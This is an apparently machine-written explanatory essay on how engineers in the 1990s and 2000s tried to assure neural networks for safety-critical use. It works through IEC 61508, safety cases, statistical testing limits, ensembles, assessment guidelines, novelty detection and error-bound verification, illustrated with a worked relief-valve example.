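# Neural networks for safety-critical systems in the 1990s and 2000s: rule extraction, rule insertion, fuzzy self-organising maps and safety cases

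## Why safety engineers kept neural networks in advisory roles

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from simple connected units and trained on examples. By the end of the 1990s, industry was using neural networks in medicine, process control and defence, where a wrong answer can injure someone. Safety-critical software has to pass an assessment before it goes into service, but nobody had a convincing way to assess a neural network. Engineers therefore mostly confined networks to advisory roles, where the network made a recommendation and a person or another system made the final decision.

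During the 1990s and 2000s, a small group of researchers tried to move neural networks beyond advisory roles. They wrote human-readable rules into networks, extracted rules after training, restricted what a network could learn, and organised the resulting evidence into a structured safety argument. Much of the work came from the University of York. In their 2003 paper *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly of York set out what a network would need before engineers could trust it in a highly dependable role. In such a role, a wrong output can lead to a hazard without anyone having a chance to catch it.

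### A network for a relief valve

Each unit in a network takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold. For inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and threshold θ, the result is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ − θ. The simplest units output 1 if s is above zero and 0 otherwise. Networks of the 1990s more often passed s through a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 where s is zero. Because the curve is smooth, a training algorithm can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the output. In the standard design, the multi-layer perceptron, units are arranged in layers and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

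A network that decides when to open the relief valve on a pressurised tank can be small enough to follow by hand. It receives three yes/no inputs, coded as 1 or 0: H (temperature high), P (pressure high) and F (pump failed). The pump draws fluid off the tank, so high pressure falls on its own as long as the pump works and the tank stays cool. The valve should therefore open when the pressure is high and either the temperature is also high or the pump has failed. One sigmoid unit can compute this with weights of 2 for H, 2 for F and 4 for P, a threshold of 5, and any output above 0.5 read as "open". With P and H on, the weighted sum minus the threshold, s, is 6 − 5 = 1 and the output is 0.73, so the valve opens. With P alone, s is −1 and the output is 0.27, so the valve stays shut.

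The hazardous output is the one that keeps the valve closed when it should be open, because pressure can then build until the tank bursts. Opening the valve needlessly wastes fluid and could also endanger people, depending on what is in the tank and where the valve vents. We assume here that it vents somewhere harmless.

Engineers train a network when they cannot write down the correct answers in advance, as they could for a task with only eight possible inputs, or when they do not understand well enough how the inputs affect the output. They collect examples with known answers, called the training set, and use an algorithm to find weights that reproduce those answers. They hold back other examples as a test set and count the network's errors on them to measure generalisation, which is how well the network performs on inputs not used in training.

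Suppose the valve's weights had come from plant records in this way, and the pump had never failed on a day when the pressure was high and the tank was cool. The records would then cover seven of the eight rows. Weights of 2 for H, 4 for P and 0.5 for F, with the same threshold of 5, would fit all seven.

| Inputs that are on | Valve should be | Output with weights 2, 4, 2 | Output with weights 2, 4, 0.5 |
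|---|---|---|---|
| none | closed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| H | closed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P | closed | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| F | closed | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| H, P | open | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| H, F | closed | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| P, F | open | 0.73 | **0.38** |
| H, P, F | open | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The second network makes no errors on the records but leaves the valve shut in the one situation missing from them. A test set drawn from the same records would not expose the fault, because it would lack the same row. An engineer can test all eight rows here, but thirty yes/no inputs would give more than a billion, and most real networks take continuous measurements, whose possible values cannot all be listed.

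Further training can correct one error and introduce another. For each example, the algorithm compares the output y with the correct answer t and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. For a single sigmoid unit, the change in weight wᵢ is η(t − y)y(1 − y)xᵢ, where η sets the step size, and the threshold moves the opposite way. Back-propagation, the usual algorithm, carries the same calculation back through several layers. If the faulty network is trained on the missing row five times in succession with η set to 1, its output for that row passes 0.5 on the second step and reaches 0.74 on the fifth. But every step also raises the weight on P and lowers the threshold, so after the fifth step the output for P alone is 0.51. The valve now opens on high pressure alone, where before it correctly stayed shut.

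In this case the lost answer is only a nuisance, but a network with thousands of weights could lose any answer. Kurd and Kelly list this forgetting among the problems that any safety case for a network would have to overcome. Their list also includes noisy training data, the choice of when to stop training, and the risk that training settles in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere.

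### How safety-critical software won approval

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are system states that could lead to harm to people or the environment. Software becomes dangerous through the equipment it controls, such as a valve or a brake, so the engineers first ask what could go wrong with the plant as a whole and then what the software must do about it.

Kurd and Kelly describe the usual order of work. In preliminary hazard identification, engineers list the proposed system's potential hazards, such as rupture of the tank. In risk analysis and functional hazard analysis, they estimate how severe and how likely the resulting accidents would be. In a preliminary system safety assessment, they check whether the proposed design can meet the safety requirements, and refine those requirements where it cannot. Once the system exists, they carry out a system safety analysis to gather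 evidence that it meets the requirements. During this work they use structured techniques to find failures, such as considering what would follow if the system failed to perform each function or performed it wrongly. Another technique is to apply a set of guide words to the design. For the valve, "no" would mean that it never opens, and "late" that it opens after the tank has ruptured.

The more safety depends on a function, the more evidence engineers need. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes worldwide standards for electrical equipment, set out a scale for this in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), known as IEC 61508. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the strictest, and recommends design and checking techniques for each. It also limits the reliability that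 anyone may claim for a single system. The lowest failure rate that may be claimed is an average of one failure in 100,000 demands for a system that acts only occasionally, such as a relief valve, and one dangerous failure in a billion hours for a system in constant use.

A presentation from an event of the automation engineers' society (ISA, 2024) shows the same arrangement in a modern process plant: pressure sensors on a vessel, a programmable controller and a shutdown valve, with an integrity level that engineers allocate from the hazard and risk analysis. A neural network would replace the controller in that chain. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996) starts from the premise that in a safety-critical environment every element of the system, including the neural network, must be dependable.

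Numerical failure rates do not suit software well, however. Brazendale, a specialist in safety-related control systems at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes random hardware failures as the product of physical faults such as wear and tear. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that a design mistake produces the same wrong output every time the triggering input occurs. The faulty valve network, for example, will fail whenever the pump stops with high pressure in a cool tank, so its failure rate in service is the rate at which that happens. Much of IEC 61508's software part therefore consists of techniques for preventing systematic faults or controlling those that remain.

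The last product of the work is the safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence required one for software under Defence Standard 00-55 of 1996. The standard's definition, which Kurd and Kelly reproduce, calls for a "well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence" that the software satisfies the safety aspects of both the statement of technical requirements and the software requirements specification. A safety case under this definition therefore requires a specification.

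The evidence for such an argument comes from testing and analysis, and for neural networks the important distinction is between black-box and white-box evidence. Black-box evidence uses only inputs and outputs, such as a count of the errors a network makes on a set of examples. White-box evidence comes from analysing the internal structure that produces the outputs. With ordinary software, an engineer can read the line of code that opens a valve and trace the conditions under which it runs. Kurd and Kelly's main criticism of neural networks was that a typical network's behaviour is spread across its weights in a way no one can follow, which leaves the assessor with little besides test results. For high-criticality uses they wanted arguments from analysis as well as from testing, and they found that earlier work on networks overwhelmingly concerned testing.

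### Learning from examples against a written specification

The people who ran this approval process expected to know what the software should do before anyone built it, but developers train a network because nobody can specify this fully. The conflict appears in specific requirements in the software part of IEC 61508. For example, the standard requires engineers to check each module's source code against its specified design, using static methods such as inspection and review. A neural network's code would pass easily, because it is only a few lines that multiply, add and apply a sigmoid. The good valve network and the faulty one share these lines and differ only in the weight on F.

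IEC also requires engineers to verify a system's application data for the "correctness of the data values". Weights seem to count as application data, and engineers can check the valve's weight because anyone can work out that 0.5 is too small. In a large network, however, no individual weight has a correct value. Many different sets of weights give nearly the same outputs, and no document states what the weight between two given units should be.

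Learning in service makes the problem worse. After a software modification, IEC highly recommends reverifying the changed module at every integrity level and revalidating the complete system at levels 3 and 4. Each adjustment of the weights seems to count as a modification, so a network that kept learning would need endless revalidation. The simple solution is to freeze the weights before deployment. Kurd and Kelly describe this as a typical constraint, but warn that such constraints can remove part of the network's appeal.

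Several years earlier, Morgan and Austin at York had written in *Safety critical neural networks* (1995) that there were no "rigid" methods for specifying a neural network, meaning methods not open to misinterpretation. Neural networks had no equivalent of conventional software's well-established informal methods, or of its formal methods, a fashionable research area in which engineers write the specification in mathematical logic. Morgan and Austin also pointed out that designers handle a complex conventional system by splitting it into components and analysing each one, whereas a neural network is hard to divide into useful parts and may remain complex at every level.

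Their paper also suggests that, if someone devised a rigid specification method, one might expect it to be fairly easy to prove that a network conforms. It might be easier than for ordinary software, because a network is mathematically simple and statistical methods for studying it exist. They called this belief tempting, but their reason for caution had more to do with the tasks than with the networks. People apply networks to problems whose solutions are formally ill-defined, so existing verification methods would probably fail and more complete testing might have to replace them.

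Harper reached a similar view from formal methods in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*. He was a doctoral researcher at the University of the West of England, and he wrote the paper after a debate in autumn 2000 on York's mailing list for safety-critical systems. One contributor, Ken Frith, had asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for a system that changes itself as it learns. Harper answered that formal methods help engineers to define a system without contradictions and to turn the definition into code without adding errors, but don't help them to judge whether the definition describes the right behaviour. Every formal system takes some statements as axioms, and in software design the required behaviour is one of them. A proof that the valve controller matches its specification is therefore only as good as the specification. When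 engineers give a task to a network because they cannot specify it, they have no specification to prove the network against.

Harper passed on the list contributors' collective advice for anyone who had to build such a system immediately. Developers should first try to redesign the system so that it did not need artificial intelligence. If the customer refused, they should isolate or interlock the intelligent part with conventional components, based on an ordinary hazard analysis. If that was also impossible, they should withdraw from the project, and cite the professional codes of practice if the customer sued. Harper applied this advice to neural networks and other adaptive systems as well as to older rule-based programs.

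Engineers who cannot specify everything a network should do may still be able to specify what it must never do, and an interlock can enforce that. Nobody may know the best moment to open a valve on a complicated reactor, for example, but "never leave it shut when the pressure is high and the pump has failed" is a complete rule that can be checked. An engineer can build a simple circuit that opens the valve under exactly those conditions, whatever the network's output. The safety argument then depends on the circuit rather than the network. This is a reasonable design, but it works only if someone has identified every dangerous condition and a safe action exists for each. An aircraft in flight, for instance, may have no safe action equivalent to opening the valve.

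### Where industry was using networks

Industry was still interested in neural networks. *Artificial Neural Networks* (Kosiński and Kozłowski, 1998) presented the technique to occupational safety specialists as a modern system for safety control. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox, 2001) summarised a two-year study of process monitoring and control involving the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, the computer services company EDS and 24 international companies based in Britain.

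In 2001 the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*, a review by Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University. Kurd and Kelly describe it as an extensive survey of the areas in which people were using networks for safety-related work, and name medical systems, industrial process control and defence as typical areas. They add that the networks' roles had remained advisory because no one had produced a convincing safety argument, and that the systems had improved performance without enough assurance. Kurd and Kelly base this judgement on the lack of safety arguments, and do not cite accidents that networks had caused or error rates worse than those of the methods that networks replaced.

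A network in an advisory role can also cause serious harm when it fails. The ILO Encyclopaedia's account of the draft that became IEC 61508 lists two kinds of failure that the standard should prevent: a control system fails and the process runs out of control into a fire or toxic release, or an alarm or monitoring system fails and the operators do not get the information they need. Suppose the valve network only lights a lamp, and the operator opens the valve by hand. If the operator also watches a pressure gauge, little harm is done when the lamp fails to light. But if the lamp has been reliable for years and the operator has stopped looking at the gauge, the network in effect controls the valve, even if its documentation calls it advisory. The advisory label therefore lowers the burden of proof only where the operator would notice the danger without the network.

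### What IEC 61508 said about artificial intelligence

The York group later summed up the international standard with two claims that do not closely match its text. The group wrote that the standard allowed neural networks in safety-critical systems only at the lowest integrity level, and that it mentioned them as possible "safety bags".

The first comes from a single row, "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", in the software part's table of architecture techniques. IEC makes no recommendation for or against the technique at level 1 and rates it "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4. That rating strongly discourages the technique but doesn't ban it. A developer who uses a technique with this rating should explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor.

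The row is also narrower than the York summary implies. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), the Bureau of Indian Standards' reissue of the standard's companion volume on techniques, explains that the row covers programs that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance while the system runs, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification and check against it. The works cited there are a 1986 paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook with expert systems in its title. The row therefore refers to the rule-based artificial intelligence of the 1980s, used to repair faults. Neither the row nor its explanation mentions neural networks, and a network trained to operate a relief valve does not correct faults in this sense.

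The same volume describes a safety bag as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification, whose sole task is to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, even if they are not correct. The circuit that opens the valve when pressure is high and the pump has failed would be a simple safety bag. This entry does not mention neural networks either. Its only visible connection with artificial intelligence is the title of the one paper it cites, on the use of AI techniques to improve software safety, which may be where the York reading started. Even taken at face value, that reading would not have helped much. IEC recommends safety bags at levels 2 to 4, where it advises against AI fault correction, and the bag must itself qualify at the appropriate integrity level, so a neural network inside it would need the same evidence that was missing for using one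 in the main computer.

The York summary is more accurate as a description of practice. Engineers did read the row as a judgement on artificial intelligence in general. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's guidance for its customers, interprets the 2010 edition this way, with the same ratings, and gives excessive complexity as a main objection. Removing the row would not have been enough to clear neural networks for use, because the IEC standard also highly recommends static analysis of the software at level 2 and above, and formal proof at level 4. Nobody in the 1990s knew how to do either for what a trained network had learned. Guidance on using AI inside safety functions came much later, in the technical report published in Australia as Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024).

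## Testing, redundancy and error bounds as evidence of safety

Engineers could not use static analysis or formal proof, so they looked for evidence that did not depend on reading the network as a set of rules. They could test the network, combine the outputs of several networks by majority vote, check how the developers had worked, monitor for unfamiliar inputs in service, or calculate the largest error the network could make. Testing is the most familiar of these methods, and a short calculation shows how much it can establish.

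### How many tests are enough

Suppose a network fails on each demand with some unknown probability p. If the demands are independent, the network passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, an engineer can rule out with 95% confidence any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To claim a failure probability below 0.0001 per demand, the engineer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails and the network is left unchanged, the total rises to about 47,000.

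For a system in constant use, the same formula works with hours in place of tests. Showing that a system meets IEC 61508's strictest limit, one dangerous failure in a billion hours, would take about 3 billion hours (342,000 years) of failure-free running. Such a strict limit can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the similar limit used in civil aviation still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

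The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real demands and occur in the same proportions, that p stays constant, and that the tester recognises every wrong output. Suppose the combination that defeats the faulty valve network, which leaves the valve shut when the pressure is high, the pump has failed and the tank is cool, makes up one in 100,000 demands at one plant. A run of 30,000 realistic tests has a 74% chance of never including it, and the engineer's claim of less than one failure in 10,000 would be correct. But at a plant with a bad pump, where the combination makes up one demand in 100, the same network would fail a hundred times more often than claimed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure holds only for a particular environment and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Paven similarly advised developers to check that conditions at a new site are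 identical before copying a network there, and to retrain and retest if in doubt.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with the observer's prior beliefs. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system survives a further time t after running without failure for a time t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of surviving as long again as it has already run, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see it run that long without failure. Strong prior beliefs would reduce the testing needed, but they require their own evidence. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe that before testing starts.

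Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), worked through the practical ways of shortening the tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, for one failure. Testing a single copy would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The wait is much shorter for a system that receives few inputs, provided that the tests run faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 32 years for a system with one input an hour, and to 16 days for a system with one a month.

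The main difficulty in testing a frozen network to a high standard is knowing the right answers. Running enough tests looks feasible, because a relief valve may act less than once a month and the network can calculate its output in far less than a tenth of a second. However, Butler and Finelli point out that the tester must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. With a neural network, this may mean asking an expert or waiting to see what happens in the plant. The plant may never have produced as many as thirty thousand realistic examples with trustworthy answers.

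Correcting the faults found in testing brings diminishing gains in reliability. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the debugging of a command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Debugging removes the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause one. Each correction can also add a new fault, and only another long run of the software can give confidence that it has not. This objection is stronger for neural networks, because retraining to correct one answer can make others wrong, as it did for the valve.

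Engineers still use statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at level 4, while noting that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands, which is enough for some protective systems.

### Letting several networks vote

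Engineers build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by running several copies and taking a vote. Identical copies of a program would all make the same mistake, so for software, separate teams write different versions from one specification. Butler and Finelli show how much this could help if the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, two or more will fail on the same execution about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, the probability that the voted system fails within an hour would be about one in 100 million. Without independence, that probability could be as high as about one in 100.

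Experiments have contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite one in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together so much more often than they would have if their failures were independent that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption with 99% confidence.

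Littlewood and Strigini explain how versions written by teams that never speak to each other can still tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and when one version fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then has a failure probability of 0.001. If failures were independent across all inputs, at least two of three versions would fail together about three times in a million. They would actually do so 280 times in a million, because all the failures fall on the same 1% of inputs. Majority voting would therefore make the system between three and four times more reliable than a single version, rather than the over 300 times that independence would give.

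Developers can produce different versions of a neural network with little effort by training several networks from different starting weights or on different examples. They can then combine the networks' outputs to form an ensemble, or committee. Sharkey and Sharkey of the University of Sheffield devoted *Combining Diverse Neural Nets* (1997) to the subject. In a master's thesis at Aston University, Fischer (1997) claimed that a committee would be more reliable than any single network a developer could obtain, and that the gain could be dramatic.

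Averaging the outputs of a committee of networks guarantees only that the committee's squared error is no larger than the average squared error of its members, so the best member may still do better than the committee. The gain also depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. If each of M networks has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is v(1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ). Ten networks with uncorrelated errors reduce the variance to 0.1v. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.55v, and adding more networks cannot bring it below 0.5v.

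Networks trained on the same data are likely to make related errors. The seven rows of the valve's records fit a rule that opens the valve if the pressure and the temperature are both high, regardless of the pump. A network with weights of 2 for H, 2 for P and 0 for F, and a threshold of 3, computes exactly this rule. The records contain no example that would correct a network that had learned it. Three networks trained from different starting weights could therefore all leave the valve shut on the missing row, and a vote among them would not correct the error. Adding records from another plant would help far more than adding a fourth network.

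Voting may well make a system safer, but it does little to help an engineer prove this. If two of three versions fail together, the vote fails, so the system fails at least as often as any two versions fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that to claim one failure in a billion hours, the engineer must show that joint failures are at least that rare, which requires the same impossibly long tests as before. Fischer left a similar question open for neural networks, asking whether an assessor could examine the members of a committee one at a time or only the committee as a whole.

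### The Aston and Lloyd's Register guidelines

If tests of the finished network did not provide enough evidence of safety, the way its developers had gathered data and trained it might provide more. Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, commissioned Aston University in Birmingham to develop guidelines for its software assessors. Paven, whose 1996 thesis covers the project's first year, wrote that the company saw a potential new market, but that its credibility would suffer and it might be liable if a network it had certified caused a serious accident. He left the guidelines out of his thesis because they were confidential, but Fischer's 1997 thesis included some revised extracts.

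*Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) treats a network as a statistical model, like a regression line with many more parameters. The program that trains and runs the network is short and does not depend on the application, so assessors can check it by conventional means, much as they would a compiler. Only the data and the weights are specific to the application. Since the data are in effect part of the program, developers should keep them under the same control as other project documents. They should also record the random numbers used to set the starting weights and divide up the examples, so that someone else can repeat the training and get the same network.

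An assessor following the guidelines examines how the developers defined the problem, collected and analysed the data, trained both simple and complex models, and tested the result. The guidelines require both a controlled development process and a network that passes its tests, because neither is enough alone. Safety engineers later distinguished these as process-based and product-based arguments. The scheme covered only multi-layer perceptrons and radial basis function networks (whose units respond most strongly to inputs near a chosen centre). The Aston group estimated that 70 to 80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control were of this kind. The scheme excluded networks that learned without known answers and networks that controlled equipment directly.

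The group tried the guidelines on two real projects. Questar, a commercial product from Oxford University and Oxford Instruments, used radial basis function networks to score how awake a patient was from second to second, using electrical recordings of the brain. It analysed a night's sleep in ten seconds, compared with about an hour for a person. The assessors praised the testing, which included comparisons with 7,200 samples scored by hand. Even if the network had agreed with the expert on every sample, and the samples had been independent, the 3/n rule would have supported a claim no stronger than one error in 2,400. That may be good enough for Questar, since clinicians used it as a diagnostic aid.

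The assessors still found several weaknesses. The developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project. The product tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as "wakefulness" and had no check for them. Nobody had studied the effect of using a different type of recorder. The developers had not asked clinicians how serious each kind of mistake would be.

The last omission matters because the right threshold between one answer and another depends on how serious each mistake is relative to the other. If an output y is a sound estimate of the probability that the valve should open, and wrongly leaving it shut is k times as bad as wrongly opening it, the valve should open whenever y exceeds 1/(1 + k). Setting k to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to one third. The faulty network gives 0.38 for its missing row and 0.27 for high pressure alone, so this change would make all eight of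 its answers correct. A real burst tank would be far more than twice as bad as some wasted fluid, so the threshold should be lower still, although the valve would then open needlessly more often.

The group's second case study was one of Aston's own projects, a network for an engine management system. Manufacturers set ignition timing and fuel injection from lookup tables, which engineers fill in by adjusting a test engine until they are satisfied. Each input is typically divided into 16 bands, few of the resulting cells contain measurements, and the system interpolates between them. The network would replace this interpolation with a smooth function. The project had so far shown only that the idea worked on part of the problem. The assessors found the technical work good but could not easily trace the design back to the requirements, which nobody had prioritised. The developers had also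 assumed that measurement errors followed a bell curve of constant width, without checking whether this was true or whether it mattered.

Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to validate a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. The case studies show that the guidelines can reveal real omissions, and Paven reports that they exposed technical mistakes in both projects. But neither project required high dependability, and neither study showed that networks passing the assessment fail less often in service. The paper also acknowledges that assessors had to judge some points by rules of thumb, which was undesirable for the highest integrity levels. Even a good record for a development method would be weak evidence about its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone who began with no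 knowledge of the method should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a one in twelve chance that the next attempt fails.

Rodvold took the concern with process further in *A Software Development Process Model for Artificial Neural Networks in Critical Applications* (1999). The York group objected that his process assumed a complete specification and relied heavily on documentation. The Aston case studies support the first objection, since neither team had set numerical targets at the outset. Nabney and colleagues thought this was often unavoidable, because nobody can predict how well a network will perform before training it. They suggested deriving minimum performance from the safety argument at the start and tightening the specification once a trial had shown what was feasible. Good documentation lets an assessor reconstruct how the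 valve network came to ignore the pump, but it doesn't correct the network's behaviour.

### Unfamiliar inputs and error bars

Monitoring a network in service can supply some of the evidence that was missing before deployment. Nabney and colleagues recommend novelty detection, which Christopher Bishop had proposed in *Novelty detection and neural network validation* (1994). A network is usually more accurate on inputs that resemble its training examples, so the monitor measures how common inputs like the current one were in the training data and gives a warning when they were rare.

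To build a monitor, developers first estimate the density of the training data, which is how thickly the examples lie around each possible input. Fischer recommends a mixture model, a sum of a moderate number of bell-shaped humps with positions and widths fitted to the examples. In service, the monitor calculates the density at each new input and gives a warning if it falls below a chosen threshold. The estimate has to cover all the inputs together because the valve's records contain high pressures, failed pumps and cool tanks, but never all three at once. A check that each reading lies within its usual range would miss that combination. The density there would be near zero, so the monitor would give a warning, even though a test set from the same records could not contain the case.

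A warning is useful only if the system can respond safely, for example by opening the valve or calling an operator. Raising the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also produces more false alarms. The network can still give wrong outputs for familiar inputs, for example where the training data were mislabelled. The monitor is therefore evidence only that the network is operating in conditions like those in which its developers tested it. Nabney and colleagues add that the monitor can help to show when the plant has changed since the data were collected.

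Error bars give a range of likely values for each output. Developers can calculate them with a Bayesian method, working out how plausible many different sets of weights are, given the data, instead of choosing a single set. In the version that Fischer presents, the variance of the prediction is 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g, where 1/β is the variance of the noise in the training answers, g lists how fast the output changes with each weight, and the matrix A measures how tightly the data and the developers' prior assumptions fix the weights. The second term grows when the output depends on weights that the data hardly constrain. Bishop and three co-workers had shown in 1995 that these error bars are related to the density of the training data, which connects them with novelty detection.

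Fischer describes three alternatives. Developers can train a second network to predict the first network's squared errors. They can also remove the training examples one at a time, retrain on the rest, and use the resulting errors to train a network that estimates the error from the distance to the nearest example. The third option is to calculate how noise in the inputs affects the output. He acknowledges that no method covered every source of error, and that all of them assumed training data without gaps, contradictions or excessive noise. This was a practical concern for Questar, whose developers had constructed error bars that the assessors found unreliable on new data.

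Fischer nevertheless made error bars the basis of a safety case. He defined the dangerous failure as one in which the true value lies beyond a safety limit while the network's error bars lie entirely on the safe side, so that nobody receives a warning. For each possible input x, he takes the probability that the true value t exceeds the limit t_f, multiplies it by the density of x, and adds up the results:

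failure probability = ∫ P(t > t_f | x) p(x) dx

With many inputs, the integral is too large to calculate directly, so he proposed a Monte Carlo method to estimate it from a large number of random points. The assessor would then look up which safety integrity level the estimate satisfies.

This avoids the long wait of life testing, because the random points come from a model and take almost no time to generate. But the estimate is only as accurate as the model. Suppose a network predicts that the pressure in a tank will peak at 9 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the tank bursts at 10 bar. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of bursting is about 0.0004. If the standard deviation is really 0.4, the chance is about 0.006, over fourteen times higher. In both cases, error bars of two standard deviations stay below 10 bar, so they don't show that the tank could burst. Such small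 probabilities depend on the far end of the curve, where the developers have the fewest examples.

Fischer concluded that an estimate of a network's failure rate would be "better founded than the estimates associated with traditional software". He had not tried the calculation on an industrial system, which he listed as future work, and he wondered whether a single number oversimplified the problem. His method makes its assumptions explicit, which is an advantage over an unexplained test score. But an assessor would need test data to check those assumptions, and there would not be enough data on the rarest failures.

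### Bounding the error over every input

Ordinary software can behave correctly for one input and differently for the next. Littlewood and Strigini identify this as a main reason why software is harder to test than a bridge, where an engineer can test with a heavy load and infer that lighter ones are safe. The output of a network of smooth units has no sudden jumps. If engineers can calculate how steeply it can change, a test at one point also gives information about nearby points.

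Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, studied networks trained to replace lookup tables in aircraft control systems. The networks were polynomial, meaning that their units compute sums of powers and products of their inputs. The weights were fixed and signals passed in one direction only, so the same input always gave the same output. The researchers wanted to verify, without testing every combination of inputs, that none could produce an undesirable output.

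The key quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Engineers can calculate an upper bound on it from the network's weights. A sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so the output of the valve unit, which has a weight of 4 on pressure, can change by at most 1 per unit change in pressure. For a network with several layers, they can combine the layers' bounds to get one for the whole network.

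*Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent by Zakrzewski related to the aerospace company Goodrich's work, starts with a rectangular range that contains every permitted input and chooses test points within it. For example, with one input, a table might give a control setting for airspeeds from 100 to 300 knots. An engineer compares the network with the table every 2 knots, at 101 points, and finds that they differ by no more than 0.01 at each. Every airspeed in the range is within 1 knot of a test point. If neither the network's output nor the table's value can change by more than 0.005 per knot, the difference between them can grow by at most 0.01 over that distance. The network is therefore within 0.02 of the table at every airspeed in the range, including those not tested.

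This is a much stronger result than a test score, and it doesn't depend on how often each airspeed occurs. But the engineer can obtain it only because the table supplies the right answer everywhere. A network that matches a table perfectly will also repeat any mistakes in it. The engine management project had no such reliable table. Most of the cells in its table were empty, and the developers wanted a network because they distrusted the interpolation between the filled cells.

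The number of test points also rises steeply with the number of inputs. Covering two inputs at the same spacing takes 10,201 points, and covering six takes over a trillion. Zakrzewski acknowledged in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004) that this exponential growth limited his earlier method to problems with few inputs. This kind of testing is feasible for a flight-control table with two or three inputs, but not for a network that takes an image as input.

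For small, frozen networks, the bound answered much of the charge that engineers could only test networks as black boxes. It comes from the weights as well as from tests, so it is white-box evidence, even though nobody has to understand what any weight means. It can also help where no complete reference exists, because Hull and colleagues bounded the output itself as well as the error. Suppose the valve's pressure and temperature readings vary continuously from 0 to 1, and the valve must open whenever the pressure is at least 0.9 and the pump has failed. All the weights are positive, so the worst case is a pressure of 0.9 with a temperature of 0. The sound network's weighted sum minus its threshold is then 3.6 + 2 − 5 = 0.6, which is above zero, so the valve opens in every such situation. For the faulty network the figure is −0.9, so the check exposes the fault without any plant records.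 Kurd and Kelly wanted analytical arguments of this kind, but they also wanted to understand the behaviour that the network had learned, which a bound does not describe.

Hull and colleagues reported in 2002 that the US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying a software tool, based on their methods, for use on flight-control networks. Approval would have let engineers use the tool's results as evidence, but each network would still have needed its own safety argument. Later research on formal verification pursued the same goal for larger networks.

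For problems with more inputs, Zakrzewski replaced the grid with random points, whose number does not have to grow with the number of inputs. His later patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, describes how to choose that number using statistical confidence intervals. The 3/n arithmetic applies again, but under much better conditions, because a computer can look up the right answer for each point. At a million comparisons per second, checking 3 billion points would take 50 minutes. If none shows an excessive error, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that such errors occupy less than a billionth of the input range. However, an aircraft's inputs are not spread evenly over that range and could stay within a very small part of it for a whole flight.

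## Inserting rules into a neural network

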